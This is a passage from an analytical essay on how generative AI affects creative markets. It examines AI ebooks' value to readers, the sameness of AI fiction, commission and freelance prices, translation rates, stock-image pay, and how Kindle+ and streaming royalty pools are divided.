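Here s_j is the book's share of all the purchases that people could have made, and s_0 is the share they didn't make. Reimers and Waldfogel set the total at ten purchases a year for every person in the United States and counted each projected rating as one purchase. The value of the whole selection to readers, their consumer surplus, is then proportional to

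ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ_j/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

with the sum taken over every book on offer. They calculated this for all of a year's new books, and again for only the human-written ones. The difference is what the AI books added:

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.443 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.59% | 0.44% | 0.20% |
| 2024 | 4.38% | 3.26% | 1.45% |
| 2025 | 9.82% | 7.23% | 3.19% |

The 2025 figure of 7.23 percent is small given that over half of that year's new books contained AI text. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues call the figure "an economic proxy rather than a judgment of literary merit" in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026).

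The calculation is simpler than it looks. New ebooks are a small part of the market as Reimers and Waldfogel define it, and in that case the gain is close to

(1/h)^(1−σ) − 1

where h is the share of all projected ratings that went to human-written books. A gain of 7.23 percent means that h was about 0.88. So AI books made up 53 percent of new releases in 2025 but got only about 12 percent of the use, and their estimated value to readers follows almost entirely from that 12 percent and from σ.

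In the January 2026 version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could raise consumer surplus by "a quarter to a half", much more than the later 7 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one was for the long run, after the market had fully adjusted, and they hadn't yet used a detector to tell AI books from human-written ones. In the abstract of the latest revision, they describe the gain as modest and give no number.

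### How much to trust the 7 percent

The model cannot show that AI books harm readers, because any extra book raises consumer surplus in it, if only by a tiny amount, as Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge in a footnote to the January version. Readers in the model see every book at once and know what each is worth to them, so a bad book does them no harm. Real readers have to spend time looking, and they sometimes buy a book they regret, which the model counts as a gain. The estimate is therefore evidence of how large the benefits are before subtracting lost time and regretted purchases, but not evidence that the benefits exceed those losses.

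Using ratings in place of sales adds a good deal of uncertainty. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two in older ebook data and found a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. Those data end in mid-2022, so they can't show whether buyers of AI books leave ratings as often as other buyers do. If buyers of AI books left ratings half as often, AI books' true share of use in 2025 would be about 21 percent and the gain about 14 percent. If they left ratings twice as often, perhaps because some sellers pay for reviews, the gain would be under 4 percent.

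The projection to six years has a similar weakness. The oldest books from the ChatGPT era were only a little over three years old when Reimers and Waldfogel counted their ratings, so they could learn how ratings grow after that age only from books that came out before 2023. If AI books sell only briefly, the projection overstates how many ratings they will have at six years.

The 7 percent gain is also relative to what readers get from one year's new releases, but most of the books available to them are older. Suppose new releases account for a quarter of the ebooks people read in a year. AI books would then make up about 3 percent of all ebook reading, and the formula would give a gain of 1.7 percent. The gain would grow as AI books from past years accumulate, if people still read them.

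The calculation removes every AI book and leaves everything else as it was, which assumes that nobody would have written any of those books without AI. But Reimers and Waldfogel count a book as AI if the detector flags any of the preview, so some of them are probably books that would have existed anyway with a few paragraphs written differently. If such books got a third of the ratings that went to AI books, the 2025 gain would fall to about 4.7 percent. The detector also can't identify authors who used a chatbot only to plan a novel, so any improvement in those novels counts as human work. This creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

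The total number of human-written books hasn't obviously fallen, which makes the assumption more reasonable. It seems fair to guess that AI books added a few percent to the value of 2025's new releases, before subtracting the time readers spent searching and the money they lost on bad purchases.

### Whether AI stories are too alike

The model also assumes that each new book has its own ε, a separate chance of matching a reader's taste. In the model, a thousand near-copies of the same romance are therefore worth as much as a thousand different romances with the same sales. If AI books resemble each other more than human-written books do, the extra choice is worth less than the model implies.

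Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is how far a single work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a group differ from each other. AI can raise novelty while lowering diversity. They describe a brainstorming study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas people came up with using ChatGPT, 94 percent overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who worked without ChatGPT were all different.

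Something similar happens with stories. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced short stories in six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. Independent readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. But AI stories from the same prompt were more alike in meaning, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.53 for the human stories.

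When one person planned the story and AI did the rest, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. Having people revise the stories also added variety but lowered the creativity ratings. So a novelist who brings their own plot to a chatbot may avoid much of the problem. However, the stories were only a few hundred words long, and the AI was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

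In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much longer stories. They took 10,272 published short stories, worked out a prompt that could have produced each one, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then scored all the stories on 304 features, mostly structural ones such as how often a story jumps in time. The AI stories clustered together, with tidy single-track plots and narrators who over-explained the themes. The human stories varied more, and their characters faced more morally ambiguous choices. A classifier that ignored style scored 93 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy when distinguishing human stories from AI ones.

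The human stories in this experiment came from published anthologies, so an editor had already selected them. Self-published romance and mystery novels often follow a formula whether a person or an AI writes them, and many readers want them to. The difference in variety between human and AI books on Amazon may therefore be smaller than in the experiment.

Part of the sameness comes from how companies train chatbots. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) links it to post-training, the stage at which developers tune a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in its fiction. Part of it also comes from how people use chatbots. In one experiment that Youngblood and colleagues cite, each person's ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the group's ideas were more alike because everyone was drawing on the same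 source.

More varied prompts seem to make AI fiction much more varied. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, generated fiction from detailed prompts that included biographies of invented authors. Within each genre, the results were less alike than a set of highly regarded human novels. This suggests that AI fiction doesn't have to be uniform, but few people who produce a book in an afternoon are likely to write such detailed prompts.

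All of these studies used stories or ideas that people produced for research, so it is still unknown how similar the AI books on Amazon are to one another. If they are close substitutes, a value of σ that Reimers and Waldfogel estimated before ChatGPT existed is too low for them, and the gain for 2025 would be closer to 3 percent than to 7. For a travel guide or a computing manual, accuracy matters more than how much the book resembles others, and neither ratings nor these measures of variety can establish whether a book is accurate.

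## What has happened to prices

Cheap AI books could benefit even readers who don't read them, if competition lowers the prices of other books. Those savings would reduce human authors' earnings unless the lower prices brought in enough extra sales. It is hard to tell whether competition has lowered prices, because the average price of creative work can fall a long way even if no one cuts their prices.

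### List prices, fees and rates

The list price of a finished work, such as an ebook, is what each buyer pays for a copy. The fee for a commissioned work is what one client pays for the whole job. Many freelancers charge by the hour or by the word instead, in which case the fee depends on how much work the job takes:

fee = hourly rate × hours

AI can lower the fee for a job without lowering the hourly rate. An illustrator who charges $40 an hour and spends ten hours on a book cover earns $400. If AI tools cut the time to five hours, the client pays $200 and the illustrator still earns $40 an hour. Whether the illustrator is worse off depends on how many more covers people order at $200. An illustrator who charges a flat $400 would earn $80 an hour with the same tools, but probably only until competitors who also had them offered to do the job for less.

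### When a lower price raises revenue

How much sales respond to a price is called the price elasticity of demand. It is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For larger changes, logarithms give a more consistent figure:

elasticity = −ln(new sales / old sales) / ln(new price / old price)

Suppose a novel sells 100 copies at $5, for revenue of $500, and the author cuts the price to $4:

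| Copies sold at $4 | Revenue | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | $440 | 0.4 |
| 125 | $500 | 1.0 |
| 150 | $600 | 1.8 |

A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

A creator who cuts prices may need a price elasticity of demand above 1 to break even. A Kindle Direct Publishing author who lowers a book's price from $2.99 to 99 cents also moves to a lower royalty rate, so breaking even takes an elasticity of about 1.5. A commissioned illustrator has to do more work for each extra order, so revenue can rise while hourly pay falls.

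Elasticity is usually higher for one book than for all books together. If a single thriller drops to $4, it can take readers from thrillers that still cost $5. If they all drop to $4, any extra sales have to come from people reading more thrillers.

### Why AI ebooks cost half as much

In the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel ran through an AI detector, AI books cost $7.93 on average and human-written books cost $16.53. The gap may mostly reflect which kinds of books people write with AI, so it doesn't by itself show that AI is undercutting human authors or that they are having to cut their prices.

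AI books can be cheaper on average than human-written books because more of them are short guides. For example, suppose short guides cost $5 and professional textbooks cost $30, whoever writes them. If 60 percent of human-written books were guides and 40 percent were textbooks, their average price would be $15. If 90 percent of AI books were guides and 10 percent were textbooks, their average price would be $7.50, or half as much.

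The real sample could have this problem because Reimers and Waldfogel drew the same number of books from every category each month. Law books, which are often expensive and seldom contain AI text, therefore count as much as romance novels. In their full sample, the average price is $14.85 if every sampled book counts equally, but $9.75 if each category and month is weighted by its number of releases. The human-written group also includes books from 2020 to 2022, when there were almost no AI books to compare them with.

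Reimers and Waldfogel's other sample, from eight narrow subcategories, gives a fairer comparison because all of its books came out between 2023 and 2025. In this sample, AI books cost $7.31 and human-written ones $12.01, a gap of $4.70 rather than $8.60. Even this sample covers genres from romantasy to economics, and it probably includes many books from traditional publishers, which tend to charge more than self-published authors.

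The human-written books' average price of $16.53 is a hint that many of them aren't ordinary self-published books. When Reimers and Waldfogel collected their data, KDP's higher royalty rate still applied only to prices up to $9.99, so few self-published authors had reason to charge between $10 and about $20.

The same arithmetic makes average prices a poor guide to what human authors charge. At the subcategory prices of $12.01 for human books and $7.31 for AI books, if AI books went from none of the new releases to half of them, the average price would fall by about a fifth, to $9.66, even if every human author charged the same as before.

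Whether human authors have cut their prices is still an open question, because Reimers and Waldfogel don't have prices for similar books by the same authors from before ChatGPT until now. Their figures do show that AI books attract far fewer readers despite being cheaper. The gap in readership would presumably be wider if AI books cost as much as human-written ones.

### How royalty rates hold ebook prices in place

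Even authors who are losing readers to AI books have good reason to keep their prices unchanged. An author who cuts a novel from $4.99 to $2.99 needs about 1.7 times as many sales to earn as much, and the royalty rate halves on prices below $2.99 or above $12.99. Some authors sell the first book in a series for 99 cents to draw readers into the rest, but charging that for every book rarely makes sense.

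For most self-published ebooks, $2.99 is effectively the minimum price and $12.99 the maximum. Competition from AI books should mainly reduce sales per book, with prices moving only within this range. List prices matter even less for authors who rely on Kindle Unlimited, since subscribers don't pay the list price.

In July 2026, Amazon raised the $9.99 price ceiling for its higher royalty rate, which will also make future price data harder to interpret. Authors who had been holding their prices at $9.99 can now charge up to $3 more without losing that rate. This could cause ebook prices to rise over the next year and hide a fall caused by AI.

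### Commissioned drawings after the NovelAI leak

Prices for commissioned art can move more freely, and in one market they fell sharply. NovelAI, a subscription service, launched an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers stole the model and its code and put them online. The files spread quickly through Chinese social media, and people who previously had little access to such tools could now generate pictures at home for free.

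Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak as a natural experiment. They collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where clients describe the picture they want, post a price range and choose among the artists who respond. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a similar group that wasn't. The exposed group was *tachie*, full-length drawings of anime characters, which NovelAI's model produces. The comparison group was wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to do well.

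They report that the average price fell 64 percent, orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent. These figures can't all be right, because a 64 percent fall in price and a 121 percent rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20 percent (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80).

The mistake is in how they turned their results into percentages. For each type of picture and each week, they worked out the average price, the number of orders and the total revenue, and then took the natural logarithm of each. Since revenue is price times orders,

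ln(revenue) = ln(price) + ln(orders)

and the estimated effects add up exactly: −0.643 + 1.210 = 0.567. Zhang and colleagues then read these numbers as percentages. That is fine for small changes, since a log change of 0.05 is a rise of 5.1 percent, but not for large ones. A log change of b is a percentage change of e^b − 1:

| | Log change | As reported | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
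| Orders | +1.210 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | +0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The converted figures are consistent, since the price ratio times the order ratio gives the revenue ratio (0.526 × 3.353 = 1.76). By these figures, prices fell by less than Zhang and colleagues report, while orders and revenue rose by more.

"Price" here means the bottom of the range that the client posted, so an order offering 50 to 200 yuan counts as 50. "Revenue" is the sum of these amounts, including orders that no artist ever completed, which were about two thirds of the total. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on completed orders alone, and also split all the *tachie* orders into personal ones and commercial ones, where the client buys the right to use the picture in a business. Converted in the same way, the results are:

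| | Average price | Orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Personal orders | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| Commercial orders | −9% | +48% | +34% |

Personal orders grew by such a large multiple because there were very few to begin with. Relative to wallpapers, personal orders rose by about 130 a week and commercial orders by about 37.

The fall in the average price looks much less alarming for established artists if cheap new orders caused much of it. Someone who wants a cheap drawing of their own game character brings down the average, but a games studio may still pay what it always did. Commercial prices fell only 9 percent. The ratio of the rise in orders to the fall in price, about 1.9, can't be treated as the elasticity of demand, because the new orders may have been for simpler pictures than the old ones.

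Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these artists gained most from AI. They did gain most in revenue, but they completed more than three times as many orders for about twice the money, so they earned roughly 40 percent less per order. Their hourly pay rose only if AI cut the time they spent on each picture by more than that, and Zhang and colleagues had no data on hours. The new artists' tiny share of orders isn't very reassuring either, since they had had less than five months to build a reputation.

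The comparison with wallpapers is also shakier than the paper suggests. Together, its results imply that wallpaper orders fell by about 26 a week after the leak, so nearly a fifth of the estimated gain of 140 *tachie* orders a week comes from a decline that may have had nothing to do with AI. Zhang and colleagues report margins of error of practically zero, but this is an artifact of grouping the errors by category with only two categories. The direction of the results is believable because the changes were so large and sudden. The exact sizes are much less certain, and they describe the first five months of a 2022 image generator.

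### Freelance writing and illustration

Early studies of freelance platforms, though now dated, recorded the first drop in demand. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 percent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2 percent less. Designers and artists had almost the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared.

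Since earnings fell more than the number of jobs, freelancers must have earned about 3 percent less per job. This could mean lower rates or smaller jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same economists, adds that experienced freelancers with higher prices lost more than others, perhaps because AI helped cheaper competitors produce work of similar quality. The economists' data included only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so the losses may have been larger than estimated.

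Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and found that posts for work that AI could easily automate fell 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Posts for writers fell 30 percent and posts for image creation fell 17 percent. Yet pay rose slightly, according to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*, and Zhu suggested that AI was mainly replacing short, simple jobs.

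If so, the average was misleading in the opposite direction from the average for books. Suppose clients post ten small writing jobs at $50 and ten large ones at $500, for an average of $275. If they then use ChatGPT for five of the small jobs instead of hiring writers, the average rises to $350, although no job pays more than before. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a separate study by Teutloff and colleagues that fits this account. It found that, among the kinds of work AI could replace, demand fell most for short-term jobs.

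Newer data suggest that the decline in writing has continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, found that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between early 2023 and early 2025. The category's share of posts then fell by almost a third in a year, from 1.84 percent to 1.27 percent in the first half of 2026. Over that year, art and illustration lost about a tenth of its share, graphic design lost hardly any, and video and animation gained about a sixth.

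More than half of the businesses that spent money on freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025, according to a February 2026 study by Ramp, a corporate card company, described in Mediabistro's *Go Freelance*. The platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent. Some of these companies may have kept hiring the same freelancers directly, which these figures wouldn't show.

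### Lower rates or cheaper freelancers

The average price clients pay can fall because freelancers lower their rates or because clients switch to cheaper freelancers. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found some evidence of switching. The study covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, and scores each job category by how much of the work a language model could do.

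Before ChatGPT, freelancers with above-average prices got more work than cheaper ones. By the last year of the data, this advantage had shrunk by about 8 percent more in the category most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Freelancers with strong credentials, portfolios and reviews also lost part of their advantage. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation. If AI makes everyone's work more alike, clients have less reason to pay extra for an outstanding freelancer.

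The average price can fall a great deal when clients switch to cheaper writers. If one writer charges $60 an hour, another charges $20, and each gets ten one-hour jobs, clients pay $40 an hour on average. If five of the expensive writer's jobs go to the cheaper one, the average drops to $30 without either writer changing their rate. A survey of rates would show no change, even though the expensive writer has lost half their income.

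Freelancers' own rates seemed fairly stable. The typical freelancer's hourly rate had a standard deviation of about $8 over the five years, compared with $46 between freelancers. But $8 is a lot to someone who charges $30, so this doesn't rule out meaningful cuts in some people's rates.

The evidence for a shift towards cheaper freelancers isn't strong. Over the whole period since ChatGPT, the shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the AI scores among job categories 2,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. Even for the last year, about 12 percent of the shuffles gave a price shift at least as large as the real one. The combination of a shift to cheaper freelancers and a smaller reward for credentials was much rarer, at 0.5 percent. The study provides little evidence about artists, because its scores measure exposure to language models. Graphic design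 scores zero and illustration 0.05, compared with 0.8 for translation.

### Why AI projects pay more but hourly rates don't

Upwork (2026) reports in its *Future Workforce Index* that freelancers who use AI earn 34 percent more per hour than those who don't. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work they do. Chin and colleagues found that hourly rates in job posts were 9 percent higher for AI-related work overall, but only about 1.5 percent higher than for other work of the same type posted in the same month.

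Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were 52 percent higher, even after the same adjustment. This seems to be because the projects take more time. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients are paying about the usual hourly rate for bigger projects, such as an AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. This helps freelancers who can get such projects, but it doesn't mean that an hour of their work has become more valuable.

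For more routine AI production, pay per contract is already falling. Upwork reports that contracts for "generative AI and creative production" grew 90 percent in a year while earnings per contract fell 13 percent, so total earnings rose by about 65 percent (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). If lower prices had caused all the growth in contracts, the price elasticity of demand would be about 4.6, which is hard to believe. More likely, many more clients wanted AI videos and images, and would have wanted them without a 13 percent discount. The figures are Upwork's own, and the company has an interest in showing that AI is good for freelancing.

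### Translation

Translators usually charge by the word, and AI has changed what they do for each word. Many clients now machine-translate a text first and hire a translator to correct it, which the industry calls post-editing. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of the European language industry in which texts that clients had already machine-translated were a common source of post-editing work.

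*Solving the Unsolvable* (2025), a paper about translating Hong Kong court judgments, puts professional translation at $0.12 a word and editing a machine's draft at about $0.04. At those rates, a judgment of 11,585 words costs $1,390 to translate and $463 to edit. A translator who earned $48 an hour by translating 400 words would have to edit 1,200 words an hour to earn the same. This may be possible if the draft is good, but if it is full of subtle errors, the translator may have to redo most of the work for a third of the rate. The editing rate comes from one company's price list, so it may not be typical.

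A translator's official rate for translation could stay at $0.12 for years while most of their work came to be paid at $0.04, so lists of standard rates are a weak guide to translators' pay. In a Society of Authors survey from January 2024, more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work to generative AI, and over 40 percent said their income had fallen, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026). Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and the survey is nearly three years old.

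The early platform studies are consistent with this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one in which the number of writing and translation jobs fell faster after ChatGPT's release than the number of freelancers looking for them. More competition for each job would probably lower rates, but this evidence doesn't show by how much they fell.

### Where the platform sets one price

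Some creators can't cut their prices. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image site where every picture costs the same, whether a person or AI made it. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and the artist gets 33 percent of the price per picture. If a buyer pays $30 a month for ten pictures, the artist gets about $1 for each picture the buyer uses.

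Other large stock-image sites also charge one price for most pictures. Goldberg and Lam suggest this is because buyers care mostly about whether a picture fits their purpose. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car has little use for a better photograph of a mountain. The site can't easily tell in advance which pictures will suit a buyer, so it has little basis for charging more for some of them.

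When the price is fixed, an artist's income per picture can change only through sales:

earnings per picture = payment per sale × sales per picture

After the site let in AI images, the number of new pictures rose about 78 percent and sales rose 39 percent, so sales per new picture fell by roughly a fifth. Before AI, about 240 of every 1,000 new pictures sold. If each sale paid the artist $1, the average picture earned 24 cents. With 1,780 pictures and 334 sales, it earns 19 cents. Artists' pay per picture has fallen as much as if the site had cut its prices by about a fifth, though buyers still pay the same.

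When prices are fixed, lower prices also can't help the market absorb a glut. On Mihuashi, cheaper drawings brought in people who would not have paid the old price. On a stock-image site with fixed prices, extra pictures can attract new buyers only by offering more choice, and an artist whose pictures stop selling can't win buyers back with a discount.

Reading and music subscriptions work in a similar way. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the service has one million works or ten million, and however many they read or play. Unless the company changes the fee or the extra works attract more subscribers, those works add no revenue and only change how creators share the existing revenue.

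## How shared subscription pools divide the money

Authors in Kindle Unlimited share a monthly pool called the KDP Select Global Fund. Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026, but almost all the figures predate the change. Amazon sets the size of the fund each month and announces it the month after. No published rule ties it to what subscribers pay. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* says only that the company reviews the size "to make it compelling for authors" to enrol their books.

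Each author's share of the fund equals their share of the pages that subscribers read for the first time. Rereading pays nothing. So:

rate per page = fund / total pages read

author's pay = rate per page × author's pages read

When Amazon introduced this system in 2015, it gave an example that the blog Writers and Authors quotes. If the fund is $10 million and subscribers read 100 million pages, authors earn 10 cents per page read. At that rate, if 100 people borrow a 200-page book and read half of it on average, its author earns $1,000.

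Kindle Unlimited paid an average of about 0.47 cents per page read in the year to August 2026, according to Breed's *Kindle Unlimited or wide?* At that rate, an author earns about $1.88 when a subscriber finishes a 400-page novel, compared with about $3.49 from selling the same book at $4.99.

### Replaced pages and extra pages

Suppose the fund is $45 million and subscribers read 10 billion pages, which is close to the real figures for October 2022. Then AI books arrive and get a billion pages, or 10 percent of the old total. What human authors lose depends on where those pages come from and on what Amazon does with the fund:

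| | Total pages | Fund | Rate per page | Human authors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI books | 10 billion | $45.0m | 0.45¢ | $45.0m |
| AI pages replace human pages | 10 billion | $45.0m | 0.45¢ | $40.5m (−10%) |
| AI pages are extra | 11 billion | $45.0m | 0.41¢ | $40.9m (−9%) |
| AI pages are extra and the fund grows 10% | 11 billion | $49.5m | 0.45¢ | $45.0m (no change) |

The rate is the same in the first, second and last rows, although human authors have lost a tenth of their income in the second row and nothing in the last. Many self-published authors follow the rate closely, but a steady rate means only that the fund and the total number of pages have changed in proportion, so human authors may still have lost income.

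The outcome in the third row couldn't happen with ordinary sales, because no other author loses a sale when someone buys an AI thriller on top of their usual books. In a fixed pool, every extra page read lowers the rate per page for everyone, including a historian whose readers have never opened an AI book. But the rate in a given country is the same for all genres, so it can't explain why Chakrabarty and colleagues found larger human losses in genres heavy with Kindle Unlimited titles. The differences between genres must have another cause, such as lost readers.

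AI books that nobody opens take nothing from the pool. Even a million of them would add no pages read, so the rate per page wouldn't change, though they could still make good books harder to find. A bad book that a reader gives up on after ten pages earns about 5 cents from the pool, whereas selling the same book for $2.99 would earn about $2 however little the buyer read.

Amazon's earlier system was easier to exploit because a chatbot-written pamphlet could have earned as much per borrow as a long novel. Amazon paid authors by the number of qualifying borrows until July 2015, when it changed the rule because authors wanted pay to reflect a book's length and how much of it people read, according to the announcement that BroadwayWorld reprinted.

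### How the fund and the rate have changed

The fund stood at $45.2 million in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. For June 2026, Amazon reported "Total KDP Select Author Earnings" of $67.0 million. The two figures measure different things, so the 48 percent difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

Author earnings include the All Stars bonus, which Amazon pays to its most popular authors on top of the fund. For October 2026, Amazon announced earnings of $71.1 million, made up of $67.7 million from the fund and $3.4 million in bonuses, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The 2022 figure leaves out the bonus, which was $1.5 million a month at the time, according to *Kindle Unlimited October 2022 KDP Select Fund edges up while readership rises*.

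If the bonus was also $3.4 million in June 2026, the fund was about $63.6 million, 41 percent more than in October 2022. Including the bonus in both months, the rise is 43 percent. The bonus more than doubled, so a slightly larger share of the money now goes to the most popular authors.

The rate per page has hardly changed. It was 0.450 cents in October 2022 and 0.462 cents in June 2026. Prices in general rose by roughly a tenth in between, so a page now buys its author a little less. Single months can mislead, because the rate often moves by 5 or 10 percent from one to the next. Averages for January to June are steadier. Those in the table come from the monthly figures that Written Word Media, a book-marketing company, has collected since the service began, with Breed's copy of them for 2026:

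| January to June | Average monthly fund | Average US rate per page | Estimated pages a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $41.9m | 0.446¢ | 9.4 billion |
| 2023 | $46.4m | 0.416¢ | 11.1 billion |
| 2024 | $51.8m | 0.424¢ | 12.2 billion |
| 2025 | $56.7m | 0.428¢ | 13.3 billion |
| 2026 | about $63.6m (June only) | 0.465¢ | about 13.7 billion |

Amazon doesn't announce the number of pages, so the last column is the fund divided by the US rate. This is a rough estimate because the fund covers several countries and Amazon pays different rates in them. The US rate is also an estimate, which Written Word Media calculates by dividing US royalties by US pages.

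Authors earned the lowest per-page rate on the list, 0.399 cents, in July 2023, even though Amazon had raised the US subscription price from $9.99 to $11.99 two months earlier. By 2026 the rate had more than recovered.

Estimated reading grew by about 45 percent between early 2022 and early 2026, much less than the number of new ebooks, which grew 2.4-fold between 2022 and 2025. Reading grew fastest between early 2022 and early 2023, when there were very few AI books. By the last year in the table, AI books were arriving in large numbers and growth in reading had slowed to about 3 percent. This is weak evidence that AI books aren't getting people to read a lot more, since the price rise and the number of subscribers also affect reading.

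Human authors as a group probably still receive more dollars from the fund than they did before ChatGPT. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, AI books accounted for about 12 percent of the use of books released in 2025. If they also accounted for 12 percent of the pages in June 2026, human authors shared about $56 million that month, compared with $45.2 million in October 2022. The human total would have fallen below its October 2022 level only if AI books had accounted for more than 29 percent of all pages, or about 20 percent after adjusting for inflation.

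But without AI books, human authors might have shared the whole $63.6 million. They would have lost nothing only if Amazon had enlarged the fund to pay for the AI pages, as in the last row of the first table. Amazon hasn't said how it sets the fund's size.

### What Kindle+ changed

Kindle+ is the new name for Kindle Unlimited, which now also pays for audiobooks. Amazon announced the change to authors on 21 October 2026. The service accepts audiobooks made through ACX, Amazon's audiobook marketplace, and audiobooks narrated by "virtual voice", Amazon's own AI narration. Only US subscribers can listen to them so far. The price stayed at $11.99 a month, according to *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus* (McNeal, 2026).

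Amazon converts listening into pages and pays for it from the same fund as reading. Authors can't earn twice from one subscriber for the same page. If a subscriber reads pages 1 to 50 of a novel and then listens to them, only the reading counts, but if they then listen to pages 51 to 100, the author earns for those as well. An author who adds AI narration to twenty ebooks therefore gains only when subscribers listen to parts they haven't read.

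The change would lower the pay per page read if listening increased the number of paid pages by a larger percentage than it increased the fund. If subscribers listened to 5 pages for every 100 they read, and Amazon paid the same rate for both, it would have to add $3.2 million a month to a $64 million fund to keep the rate unchanged. Amazon has promised extra money for listening, but it hasn't said how much, and it may later pay different rates for reading and listening. The October fund is little help in judging the effect, because it covers only eleven days of the new system.

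Caron (2026), in *Kindle+ for Authors*, sees the page rate as the only real worry and otherwise calls the change neutral to good. Robinson (2026), in *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*, is more concerned about authors who have invested heavily in ACX audiobooks, which now share a pool with AI-narrated ones. Neither had payout figures for audio. The figures for November, the first full month, are due in mid-December.

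The rules favour AI narration in one way. When an author enrols an ebook, Amazon automatically enrols its virtual voice audiobook, and the author can withdraw the audiobook alone only by unpublishing it. An ACX audiobook qualifies only if the author paid the narrator up front or narrated it themselves. Audiobooks whose narrators work for a share of the royalties, as many do when an author can't afford a fee, are excluded for now, though Amazon says it is looking at ways to include them.

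### Dividing the money by subscriber

Most music streaming services also divide a pool by share of total use, which the industry calls pro-rata division. Their pool is usually a percentage of revenue, which is the main difference from Kindle+. Spotify pays about two thirds of its revenue to the owners of the music.

The alternative, user-centred division, splits each subscriber's money among only the works that subscriber played. Suppose a service has two subscribers, who each put $7 a month into the pool. Ana leaves AI-generated piano music on all night and plays 900 tracks. Ben plays one singer 100 times.

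| | AI piano music | Ben's singer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plays | 90% | 10% |
| Pro-rata payment | $12.60 | $1.40 |
| User-centred payment | $7.00 | $7.00 |

Under pro-rata division, most of a subscriber's money can go to music they have never heard. User-centred division would help human musicians if AI tracks are mostly background music for people who stream all day. It would hurt them if AI tracks were played mainly by light listeners, whose plays would each be worth more.

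SoundCloud has used a user-centred system for many independent artists since 2021. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, now does something similar. Caron explains that Audible splits what a member paid among the audiobooks they listened to that month, in proportion to list price, and gives each author a percentage of their audiobook's share. Audible's older payment model ends on 1 January 2027, according to *ACX and Audible's New Payment Model* (Lynch, 2026).

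Kindle+, by contrast, pays authors more for subscribers who read more. A subscriber who reads twenty 400-page novels in a month earns their authors nearly $38, over three times the subscription price, while someone who reads one earns its author $1.88. If AI books are most popular with the heaviest readers, light readers help pay for those books.

### Fake plays

Pro-rata division also makes fraud profitable, because one account can generate far more in royalties than its subscription costs. The 2024 US indictment of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, alleges that he acquired hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and used 1,040 accounts to play them automatically, at about 636 songs per account per day. At half a cent a play, that comes to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

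Each account would have brought in about $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription. Under user-centred division, an account could never have brought in more than its subscription fee, so the scheme would have lost money unless the accounts were free or stolen. A million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but generative AI helps avoid this by supplying enough songs that no single one needs many plays.

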